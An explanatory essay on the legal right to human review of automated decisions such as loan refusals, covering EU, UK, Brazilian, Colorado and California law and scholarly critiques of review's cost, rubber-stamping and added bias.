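# Human review of automated decisions: request volume, reviewer capacity and added bias

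## What human review is and where the law requires it

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks what software has decided or recommended about somebody, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit, interview a candidate or settle an insurance claim. People subject to such decisions in the European Union and the United Kingdom often have a legal right to this check. People disagree about whether organisations can provide it and whether it helps when they do.

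### One refusal, two places for a person

A woman applies for a loan on her bank's website, and software scores her application from her income, debts and repayment record. Her score falls below the bank's threshold, and she receives a refusal a minute later. If nobody at the bank was meaningfully involved, the refusal is an automated decision. In data protection law, the bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it has to answer her if she objects.

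Human involvement means that a person takes part before the decision goes out. At the bank, a loan officer would have seen the file with the software's recommendation to refuse, and would have approved or rejected the application. Human intervention comes after the decision, when the applicant responds to the refusal and an officer reopens the file. The officer reads whatever the applicant has added, such as a payslip from a new job that the bank's data lacked, and confirms or changes the outcome. The officer is the reviewer in both cases, and an override is a reviewer's decision that departs from what the software decided or recommended.

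The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns organisations not to confuse human involvement with human intervention. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), describes involvement as the role people have while a decision is being made, and intervention as a case-by-case review that the affected person asks for afterwards. Spot checks do not count as intervention, because the organisation starts them rather than the affected person.

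The two forms are also connected in law. If a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, the rules on automated decisions don't apply, and neither does the right to demand human intervention. A bank whose officer carefully reviews every refusal before it is issued therefore doesn't owe the applicant a second review under those rules. If the officer rubber-stamps the software's recommendations, approving them without examining the files, the involvement is not meaningful and the applicant keeps her right, though she can't easily find that out. Organisations also misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating their recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making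 mean for AI recruitment*.

The bank's staffing needs depend on whether an officer reviews every decision (involvement) or only those that refused applicants ask to have reviewed (intervention). If the bank receives *N* applications a month and a proper look at each file takes *t* hours, involvement takes *N* × *t* hours a month. Intervention takes *N* × *a* × *q* × *t* hours, where *a* is the share of applications that the software refuses and *q* is the request rate, the share of refused applicants who ask for review.

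Suppose, for illustration, that the bank receives 10,000 applications a month, the software refuses 3,000 of them, and examining one properly takes half an hour. If an officer takes part in every decision, the work takes 5,000 hours a month, or about 33 officers at 150 hours each. If officers review refusals only on request and 2 per cent of refused applicants ask, one officer can clear the 60 files in 30 hours. If half of them ask, there are 1,500 files and the bank needs five officers.

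Involvement creates a heavy but predictable workload, which a bank short of staff can lower by spending less time on each file. Intervention usually creates less work, but the amount depends on what refused applicants choose to do. A software fault or a consumer group's template letter could raise *q* within days without any change in the bank's reviewer capacity, which is the number of cases its available reviewers can examine properly in a given period.

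### The rules on requests

In the EU, the applicant's claim rests on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The article gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between her and the controller, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented.

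A lender will normally rely on the contract or consent exception. Under either one, Article 22(3) requires the controller to provide safeguards, which must at least allow the applicant to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(3) does not apply where a law authorises the decision, as might happen with a tax or a benefit. That law must lay down suitable safeguards of its own, but the wording of Article 22 does not require them to include a human reviewer.

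Article 22 sets no time limit, but the regulation's general provisions on answering requests do. The article also does not describe the reviewer, though guidelines that European data protection regulators issued in 2017 partly do. According to the summary in PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, the reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new from the applicant.

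In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, the proposal would have altered the contract exception and might have made automated decisions easier to justify on that ground. The first compromise draft in the Council, where the member states negotiate, dropped this change. It kept another change, relevant to request numbers, that would let controllers refuse a request if they can demonstrate an abusive intention behind it. EDRi expects this to affect the use of all the rights in Articles 15 to 22.

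None of this is law yet, and Article 22 stands as it is until the EU institutions finish negotiating. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Parliament should reach its own in February. White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the institutions can begin to negotiate with each other only after Parliament has done so.

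Borrowers in the EU also have a newer and wider right. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, according to the European Parliament's summary, a consumer may obtain human intervention from the creditor whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves automated processing". The processing doesn't have to be "solely" automated, so an applicant can still ask even if a loan officer handled her file. Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* says she may ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives 20 November 2026 as the starting date, though each member state has to pass national legislation for the directive to reach borrowers. A lender may therefore have to pay staff both to take part in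 the original decision and to review it on request.

In the UK, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply retroactively. The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). A bank, for example, may now automate its refusals even if none of the three earlier exceptions applies, provided that applicants can challenge the result.

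Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behaviour. Article 22B keeps tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. These decisions require either explicit consent, or a contractual or legal ground together with a substantial public interest.

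Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the controller must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under Article 22D a minister may, with Parliament's approval, specify cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. That power could greatly affect the number of requests, because a broad definition of meaningful involvement would leave people unable to request human intervention in whole classes of decisions.

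The same Act has separate rules for law enforcement and the intelligence services. A law enforcement body may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as public security, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if nobody asks it to. The test for the intelligence services is less strict, because their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if a person has an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision", whether or not anyone uses it.

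The ICO tells controllers to act on a request without undue delay and within one month of receiving it. They may take two further months if the request is complex or the same person has made several, but they must tell the requester about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. Receiving many simple requests from different people is not a ground for an extension.

The guidance also sets tests for a proper review, chiefly that the reviewer has the training, information and power to change the result. It is still a draft and, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), will inform a statutory code of practice that the regulator has yet to write. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

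### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that these include software for evaluating people's creditworthiness. Article 14 does not give loan applicants a right to request human review. It first requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

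The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of July 2026) says overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stop it. They must also be free to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation. They should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough independent checking.

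Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance from features such as the face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't set a number of reviewers or a minimum time per case. The oversight measures need only be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

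Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the EU's legislators postponed them. The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the EU market before the relevant date must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Scoring software that reaches the market in mid-2027, and that nobody substantially modifies afterwards, could therefore stay outside Article 14 for as long as private lenders use it.

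### Three objections

The first objection is that reviewers may be unable to keep up with requests. Software can refuse thousands of people in an afternoon at almost no cost, while each review takes a trained person's time, and the UK deadline runs from the day each request arrives. If many refused applicants ask at once, the bank must either employ reviewers who sit idle in quiet months or fail to answer properly in busy ones. Some requests will also be avoidable. The ICO observes that people who receive an incomplete or unclear explanation may use their rights when they don't need to.

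A second complaint is that reviewers may be unable to check the decisions they are given. A loan officer with a few minutes, a score and no explanation of how the software reached it has little to check the score against, and agreeing is the quickest way to get through the cases. More accurate software may make this worse. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people trust accurate systems more and so are less likely to notice when they fail, which makes the most capable systems the hardest to supervise. On this view, the officer's approval only adds a human name to the refusal. The applicant may even lose her right to a later review if the bank passes that approval off as meaningful human involvement.

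Reviewers can also add bias of their own. An officer who can override the software can treat two people with the same score differently, and may do so more readily for applicants who resemble the officer. That would create a disparity, a difference in outcomes between groups such as men and women, that the software alone would not have produced. Regulators have mostly focused on the opposite danger. PANELFIT cites European guidelines that expect qualified human intervention to detect the biases of machines, and the only human failing named in Article 14 is deferring too much to the output.

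People who accept these objections draw opposite conclusions from them. If a bank cannot answer everyone who asks for review, legislators might narrow the right to ask or stop the bank from automating more refusals than it can review. If a reviewer approves everything, some people would abolish the post, some would forbid the automated decision, and others would give the reviewer more time and better information. Fear of prejudice can be a reason to let the software's refusal stand or to keep a closer watch on the officer who overrides it.

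## The case that review on request is impractical at scale

Banks automate lending decisions largely to save staff time. People who call review on request impractical argue that paying reviewers uses up much of what the bank gained from the software. If every refused applicant can ask for a person to review the decision, the bank must keep employing people who can assess applications. It must also give them the files and the authority to change a result, and train replacements when they leave. The bank can't control the expense, because it depends on how many refused applicants ask for a review.

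### How much of the saving a review duty uses up

Part of the cost is fixed. The bank pays for trained reviewers, written procedures and a system for reopening files even in a month when nobody asks. The rest rises with the number of requests, but only up to a limit. Suppose a person would have needed *t* hours to decide an application from scratch, and a reviewer needs *r* hours to re-examine a refusal. With *a* for the share of applications refused and *q* for the request rate, as before, the reviews take up this fraction of the staff time that automation saved:

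*a* × *q* × *r* / *t*

At the bank in the earlier illustration, the software refuses 30 per cent of applicants, and a review takes as long as an original decision. Reviews then use up 0.6 per cent of the time saved if 2 per cent of refused applicants ask for one, and 30 per cent if all of them do. Even if every refused applicant asked, reviews would cancel the saving only if each took more than three times as long as an original decision. Reviewers may earn more than the clerks the software replaced, so reviews may use up a larger share of the saving in money than in hours. Even so, it is an exaggeration to say that review removes the gain from automation for a lender of this kind.

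The claim that review on request is impractical is closer to the truth for small firms, which have to spread the fixed cost of review over few customers. It also has some merit for services that were automated from the start. Their owners set prices assuming that nobody would look at individual cases, and automation did not save them any staff costs that could now pay for a reviewer.

The risk of a sudden surge in requests is separate from the average cost of reviews. A bank that can easily afford 60 reviews a month may still miss the UK's one-month deadline if 1,500 people request reviews after a software fault.

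### The British proposal to remove the right

The UK came close to ending the right to review because of its cost. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had asked a small group of Conservative politicians, the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform, to propose regulatory changes that would help the economy grow after Brexit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, chaired the group. In its final report, published on 16 June 2021, the taskforce recommended dropping Article 22 of the UK GDPR because it made automating routine processes "burdensome, costly and impractical", according to Computer Weekly.

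According to Global Security Mag's *UK passes ‘adequacy’ test but are calls for GDPR protection cuts*, the taskforce's reason was that organisations using AI must also have a manual process for people who opt out of the automated one. But opting out creates more work for an organisation than review does. If applicants could opt out in advance, the bank would need staff to process whole applications, including many that the software would have accepted. A reviewer deals only with refusals, and starts with a complete file and the software's result.

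A bank relying on the contract exception in Article 22 had to offer applicants a review after the decision, but not a manual process from the start. The taskforce's complaint is stronger where the bank relies on consent, because an applicant who withholds consent needs another way to apply.

The taskforce wanted to replace Article 22 with a test of "legitimate or public interest", with guidance from the ICO. *TIGRR Warning*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, objected that the taskforce had overlooked the problem Article 22 exists to address, "a deficit in accountability", and that its proposal would probably make it worse.

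On 10 September 2021 the government put the recommendation to a public consultation, *Data: a new direction*, which Tech Monitor described as concentrating on removing barriers to innovation and reducing burdens on businesses. The government suggested that, as automated decisions became more common, maintaining the capability for human review may "not be practicable or proportionate". The government was predicting future volume, whereas the taskforce had complained about costs that organisations already faced.

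The UK government's consultation asked whether to remove Article 22. Without it, organisations could have made solely automated decisions on any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, subject to the rest of data protection law. BCS, the professional body for computing, urged the government to keep the article while AI was "still in its infancy", according to ITPro's *UK gov urged to protect human right to review AI decisions*.

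The digital rights organisation Open Rights Group raised an objection more directly about cost, arguing in *Removing the Right to Human Review* that abolishing the right would move a burden from organisations to individuals. If a bank wrongly refuses an applicant and nobody reviews the refusal, the bank saves half an hour of an officer's time. The applicant may spend many hours complaining or applying elsewhere, or may go without the loan. Counting only the organisation's costs therefore understates the total burden of abolition.

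The UK government gave up the idea of removing Article 22 in June 2022. In *Data* (2022), its formal response to the consultation, it reported that the "vast majority" of respondents opposed the removal and that respondents regarded human review as a key safeguard. Some also feared that removal would damage the UK's reputation as a trustworthy place for automated decisions. The consultation drew 2,924 responses, but the government cautioned that descriptions such as "vast majority" covered only the people who answered the particular question and did not necessarily reflect public opinion.

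The opponents won, although no one had tested the cost argument. The government's discussion of Article 22 includes no estimate of how many people had asked for review or what it had cost to answer them. Respondents did say they were confused by the word "solely" and unsure how much human involvement would take a decision outside the article. That uncertainty is a different kind of burden, because an organisation may pay for legal advice before it receives any requests.

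The government planned to recast Article 22 as "a right to specific safeguards" rather than abolish it. The Law Gazette expected this to weaken the protection. The first bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, but the next government enacted the idea in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Gazette was partly right, because the Act loosened the ban on automated decisions but kept human intervention available to the people they affect.

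Parliament did almost the opposite of what the taskforce's reasoning called for. It kept the duty to provide a manual process, which the taskforce had wanted to remove, and relaxed the limits on automating decisions. Organisations may now automate more significant decisions, and each one carries a right to human intervention, so the number of people entitled to ask for it will probably rise. If review is unworkable at scale, the Act has made the problem worse, unless ministers use their power to define meaningful human involvement broadly.

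### Brazil's veto

Brazil's general data protection law of 2018 originally entitled people to have automated decisions reviewed by a "natural person", meaning a human. Later that year the government removed those words through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect immediately but needs Congress's approval to last, as Nazareno and Pinheiro explain in a paper for the Chamber of Deputies.

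Congress restored the requirement in 2019, when it turned the measure into an ordinary law. Both houses approved the revised text unanimously, according to Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso*. The restored paragraph left the details to the national data protection authority, which was to consider the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of its data processing. The authority could therefore have required less of a start-up than of a large bank.

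President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph on 8 July 2019. He argued in *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (Presidência da República, 2019) that making every solely automated decision open to human review would make many companies' business plans unviable, "notably" those of start-ups. He said it would also interfere with banks' analysis of credit risk, so consumers would get less credit on worse terms, which would affect inflation and the conduct of monetary policy. Two ministries, the federal comptroller's office and the central bank had recommended the veto.

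The message contains no figures for any of this, and the steps from review to inflation are hard to follow. Review could affect the supply of credit if it cost lenders a great deal, or if reviewers approved many bad loans, but the president offered no evidence of either. He also did not mention the EU, where lenders had had a similar duty since May 2018. He did not explain why the authority could not have used the power that the vetoed paragraph gave it to deal with the start-ups' difficulty.

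Congress debated the veto on 2 October 2019, and the official transcript, Congresso Nacional's *18ª Sessão Conjunta* (2019), records the argument about cost. Vinicius Poit, a deputy from the Novo party, described an entrepreneur and a friend who write a program and may soon be serving 100,000 people. He asked how they were supposed to have a person review every little thing, and said humans can't review some algorithms. Joice Hasselmann, speaking for the government, said small technology firms would not set up in Brazil if they had to hire people to do the reviews.

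Orlando Silva, who had written the congressional report on the law, had told the session before voting opened that start-ups and small companies would be treated differently. Celso Russomanno, another deputy, spoke after Hasselmann and said someone had misled the government into believing firms would need thousands of new staff. He thought one person, often the owner, could do the job.

Poit was describing human involvement in every decision, while the vetoed paragraph applied only when someone asked for a review. If the program refused a tenth of his 100,000 people, and 2 per cent of those 10,000 requested a review, the two friends would have 200 cases to examine, which is a lot of work for two people but not impossible.

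Russomanno understated the work of review when he described it as correcting mistyped data, such as a mistaken criminal record. An applicant who believes the software misjudged her may have no such error to point to, and the reviewer then has to assess her creditworthiness.

A third deputy, known as JHC, accepted that large companies already had suitable staff but thought 90 per cent of the market could not meet the requirement. If he was right on both points, the sensible course was to exempt smaller firms or ease the requirement for them, as the vetoed paragraph allowed.

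The Chamber voted 261 to 163 to overturn the veto, four votes more than the 257 required, but the Senate fell short of the 41 votes also needed, so the veto stood. The result is weak evidence that Congress accepted the president's reasons. Party leaders in the Senate, including those of the MDB and PSDB, had recommended overturning the veto. The MDB's leader changed his party's position during the vote because he thought citizens needed a person responsible for their complaint. It was after eight in the evening, many senators had gone back to their offices, and the chair was having staff telephone party leaders to fetch them. An absence had the same effect as a vote to keep the veto, because 41 votes were needed however many senators voted.

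Brazilians kept the right to a review, but Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), a notice from the state-owned data processing company, explained that another machine could now carry it out. This removes almost all of the cost, because software can review a million refusals as easily as ten. Automated review may help an applicant whose data contained an error, if someone corrects the data before the software runs again. If the data were correct but the software assessed them badly, running the same program again will give the same answer. The law does not require a different program, which might give a different answer.

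The question has since returned to Congress. The Senate has passed a general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, that would give people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review. In July 2026, legislators postponed the Chamber's vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached.

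A Chamber committee has also approved a separate consumer bill on AI. Its provisions include human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Committee approval does not make the bill law, so the arrangement that followed the veto remains in place for now.

### Limits in Colorado, California and the EU

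Legislators elsewhere have tried to reduce the burden while keeping human review. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. That condition would have excused few companies, since it is nearly always technically feasible for a person to read a file, however expensive that may be.

The state repealed the Act before it took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says the new law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. The law grants human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. This wording lets a company argue that a review is possible but too expensive, which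 the earlier condition did not allow.

The new law is stricter about the reviews that do take place. According to Lathrop GPM, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its output. A company may be able to decline some reviews on grounds of cost, but it can't meet the duty by having someone glance at the score and agree.

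Colorado's definition of the technology also limits the volume of requests. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes calculators, databases and spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning. It also excludes tools that people use only to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative processing. But the law reaches further than Article 22 in covering technology that "materially influences" a decision, so a loan officer's signature would not be enough to exempt a refusal.

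Refused applicants will know about these decisions. *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the law, says they must receive a plain-language description of the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome. They will find it harder to contest a refusal to review, because individuals can't sue under the law and only the attorney general can enforce it. If a bank tells an applicant that reviewing her case would not be commercially reasonable, she can complain to the attorney general but can't ask a court to decide the point under this law.

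Regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) let consumers opt out of automated decision-making unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026). The regulations took effect in January 2026 and gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. They do not cover insurance or essential government services, both of which Colorado includes.

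The British taskforce objected to the cost of a manual process for people who opt out. The Californian arrangement addresses that complaint quite closely, because it lets a business avoid the cost by reviewing decisions on request. A company that chooses to offer appeals has presumably concluded that they are cheaper or less disruptive than a full parallel process. If review on request were just as impractical, the exception would be of no use to businesses.

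The EU's Digital Omnibus, which is not yet law, proposes an exception to the duty for abusive requests. This might help a bank when someone files repeated requests to pressure it in an unrelated dispute. It would do little about a surge after a software fault, when thousands of people ask for review because they sincerely believe the bank has made a mistake. The bank would also need staff to show abuse in each case.

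The Council's draft dropped a change to the contract exception that could have had the opposite effect. If that change had made automated refusals easier to justify, more people would have been entitled to human intervention, much as happened under the British reform.

### Abolition or limits

Most of the burdens in this argument can be reduced without abolishing the right to review. Regulators can lighten the duty for small firms, as the Brazilian Congress intended. They can also extend the deadline when many people ask at once, which the British rule could allow without taking the right away from anyone. Legislators can limit review to decisions with serious consequences, as Article 22 already does.

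Charging for review would also reduce requests, but by deterring people with little money, many of whom are asking because they were refused a loan or a benefit. The British government suggested a small fee for another data right, the right to obtain a copy of one's data, and respondents raised concerns about that too.

Supporters of abolition would need to show that the burden of reviews outweighs their benefits even with such limits in place. If a lender spends 100 hours a month on reviews, whether that time is well spent depends on how often its reviewers correct wrong refusals. Bolsonaro's veto message lists harms to business and credit but leaves out what applicants gain from a reviewer.

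Poit's remark that humans can't review some algorithms is a different sort of argument, because hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem he described. If he is right about a particular system, one could equally conclude either that review should be abolished or that a bank shouldn't use that system to refuse people.

Supporters of abolition reasonably reply that limits may leave people with a right they can't use in practice. Under a "commercially reasonable" condition, for example, the more people a company's software refuses, the more reviews it faces and the more easily it can call them unaffordable, so the right could be weakest where the most people need it. The condition may also reward poor preparation, because a bank that has dismissed all its loan officers can cite the expense of hiring new ones, an excuse unavailable to a competitor that kept a few. Exempting small firms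 has a similar weakness, since the two friends in Poit's example could refuse thousands of people without employing anyone.

These are serious faults, but a legislator could avoid most of them by basing the duty on how many people a company refuses and what they stand to lose, regardless of how few reviewers it has chosen to employ. A start-up that sorts customers for a discount could then do without a reviewer, while one that decides who gets a mortgage would have to budget for review.

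## The case that human review is a false safeguard

Some critics regard human review as a false safeguard that makes faulty software look acceptable without correcting it. A bank could hire enough loan officers to examine every refusal, but this wouldn't protect applicants if the officers couldn't tell a good refusal from a bad one. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) sets out this argument in most detail. Green writes about governments but notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere.

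### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk-scoring tools, some for criminal courts and one that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County decide which reports of neglect to investigate. He found the documents through searches, news stories and academic articles, so his counts may not be typical of laws in general.

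Green sorted the documents by how much they require of the person involved. Twenty laws or bills restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does, and twelve of those give people a right to human intervention. Fourteen documents stress discretion, meaning that somebody must be free to depart from the software's recommendation. Seven require "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but Green infers that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information.

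Green thinks all three approaches lack evidence. An organisation can escape a rule about "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve them without scrutiny. Most high-stakes government systems already leave the final decision to a person, so the rule doesn't apply to them. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and Green concludes from experiments and court records that they tend to override software in the wrong cases. On meaningful input, he cites studies that found that explaining a recommendation can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and that automation bias persists after training.

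### Why checking software is difficult

According to Green, the reviewer's task is badly designed. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to find the software's mistakes. He argues that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one's own.

Suppose a bank's software is right about 90 applicants in 100, a loan officer working alone is right about 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their decisions will differ for 26 applicants, and the software will be right about 18 of those. If the officer overrides the software whenever she disagrees with it, more than two-thirds of her overrides will be wrong. She can improve on the software only if she can pick out the cases where she is more likely to be right, perhaps because she has seen a document that wasn't entered into the software.

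A human reviewer may have little time to examine each decision. In 2025 Green told the Financial Times that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that people and software decide in different ways, so combining them may not get the best from either. Software works from what an organisation can count. A lender's score may include three missed payments but leave out the illness that caused them. A loan officer could take the illness into account, but Solove and Matsumi argue that people who work with a score give too much weight to what it measures. The officer may also have to justify departing from the score at length, but not following it.

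Warning people about the software may not help. Solove and Matsumi cite an experiment with COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Participants read the warnings that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires judges to receive with COMPAS scores, but the warnings had "no significant effect" on the participants' decisions.

The two authors say nobody has yet produced a workable blueprint for combining human and machine judgement. This makes them more wary of automation, and they don't recommend letting software decide alone. They see some value in human inconsistency, because a prejudiced officer affects fewer people, and less uniformly, than a biased program that decides every case.

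*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. It cites a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding comparison, since a pair can do worse than the software and still beat an unaided officer. The same review found that combining them improved results where the AI did not outperform people. This is a problem for Green, whose main worry is faulty software, because a reviewer may add most where the software is weakest.

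### False security and misplaced blame

Green's second claim is that if people can't do the checking, a rule that requires it does harm, because it leads officials and the public to accept systems they would otherwise have questioned.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular. If a score is not allowed to change any sentence, judges have no reason to look at it, and if it is allowed to, its errors matter. He argues that a court unwilling to let COMPAS decide alone needed evidence that judges could correct it.

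He makes the same point about any agency that expects its staff to override software often. The agency evidently doesn't trust its software, so it should improve the software or stop using it.

*Loomis* is good evidence that a promise of human discretion can help a doubtful system gain approval. It is harder to say how often this happens, because Green's survey records what policies require, not how many systems governments would have abandoned without a reviewer to offer as reassurance. The recent British reform does fit his description, since Parliament loosened the limits on automated decisions while keeping human intervention as a safeguard.

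Green also argues that mandatory oversight moves blame from the people who choose a system to the staff who operate it. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the software's vendors more responsible because they put such a system into use. He wouldn't excuse front-line staff altogether, but would judge them by whether the agency should have been using the system at all and whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to catch its errors.

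An organisation can also take credit for its software while leaving staff to answer for the mistakes. Green reports that Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that assesses job seekers, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people objected.

Experiments on bank lending give some support to the argument about blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine a two-member lending team that had done something wrong, without saying which member was at fault. In one experiment, 302 participants imagined being on a team that had discriminated against applicants. They gave themselves an average of 47.8 points of responsibility out of 100 if their teammate was an AI system, and 40.8 if it was a person. In another, 602 participants judged somebody else's team.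 For serious misconduct, they gave the human member 65.6 points if the teammate was an AI and 51.4 if it was another person. The researchers suggest that people expect more of the human because they see an AI as having less freedom to act.

A loan officer might therefore be blamed more when working with software than with a colleague. But the participants read invented scenarios, and the experiments compared one kind of teammate with another. Testing Green's claim that blame moves away from managers and vendors would require a different experiment.

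### The objection to review on request

Most of Green's argument concerns human involvement before a decision, but he also objects to human intervention afterwards. A right to request review puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed. Many of them won't know about the right or have the means to use it. Those who do may wait a long time for an answer, and a claimant who loses a benefit can fall behind on rent in the meantime. Green also expects the reviewer to judge the software's decision no better than other overseers do.

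The point about burden is a strong argument for review that starts without a request, as British law already requires when a law enforcement body withholds the usual safeguards. It doesn't justify removing the right to human review, because people who were wrongly refused would then have even less help.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, goes further and argues against a general right to a human decision. Like Green, he is concerned mainly with governments. He considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. He finds that none justifies it. On accuracy, he argues that software often makes fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. He also argues that a human decision is not always more dignified, because a hurried official who looks over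 a claimant's failings can be more humiliating than a machine.

The hardest case for Huq to answer is one he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. It seems obvious that people like Taylor should be able to ask for review.

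Huq argues that people whom the software correctly refused will also request review, and he expects some of them to persuade the reviewer. He sees no reason to think that the people with the strongest cases will be the ones who appeal, and suggests that wealth, knowledge or social class is more likely to determine who does. Reversing a correct refusal can also do harm, because the benefit may go to someone who doesn't qualify instead of someone in need.

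Whether review on request reduces errors depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of reviewed refusals that are wrong, *c* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong refusal, and *e* the chance that the reviewer overturns a right one. Review removes more errors than it adds if

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *e*

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong refusals she sees and overturns a tenth of the right ones. If she reviews every refusal and 5 per cent are wrong, she corrects 25 errors and adds 95 for every 1,000 she reviews. If she reviews only refusals that people have contested, and 30 per cent of those are wrong, she corrects 150 errors and adds 70 per 1,000. In this example, her review reduces the total number of errors only when it is limited to contested refusals.

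Most of Green's evidence concerns reviewers' poor average performance, and therefore doesn't show that review is worthless when people ask for it. Much depends on whether people who were wrongly refused are more likely to ask. Huq is right that nobody should assume they are, but he offers no data on who asks. His prediction about wealth and class would defeat the case for review only if wealth and class affected who asks much more than being wrongly refused does.

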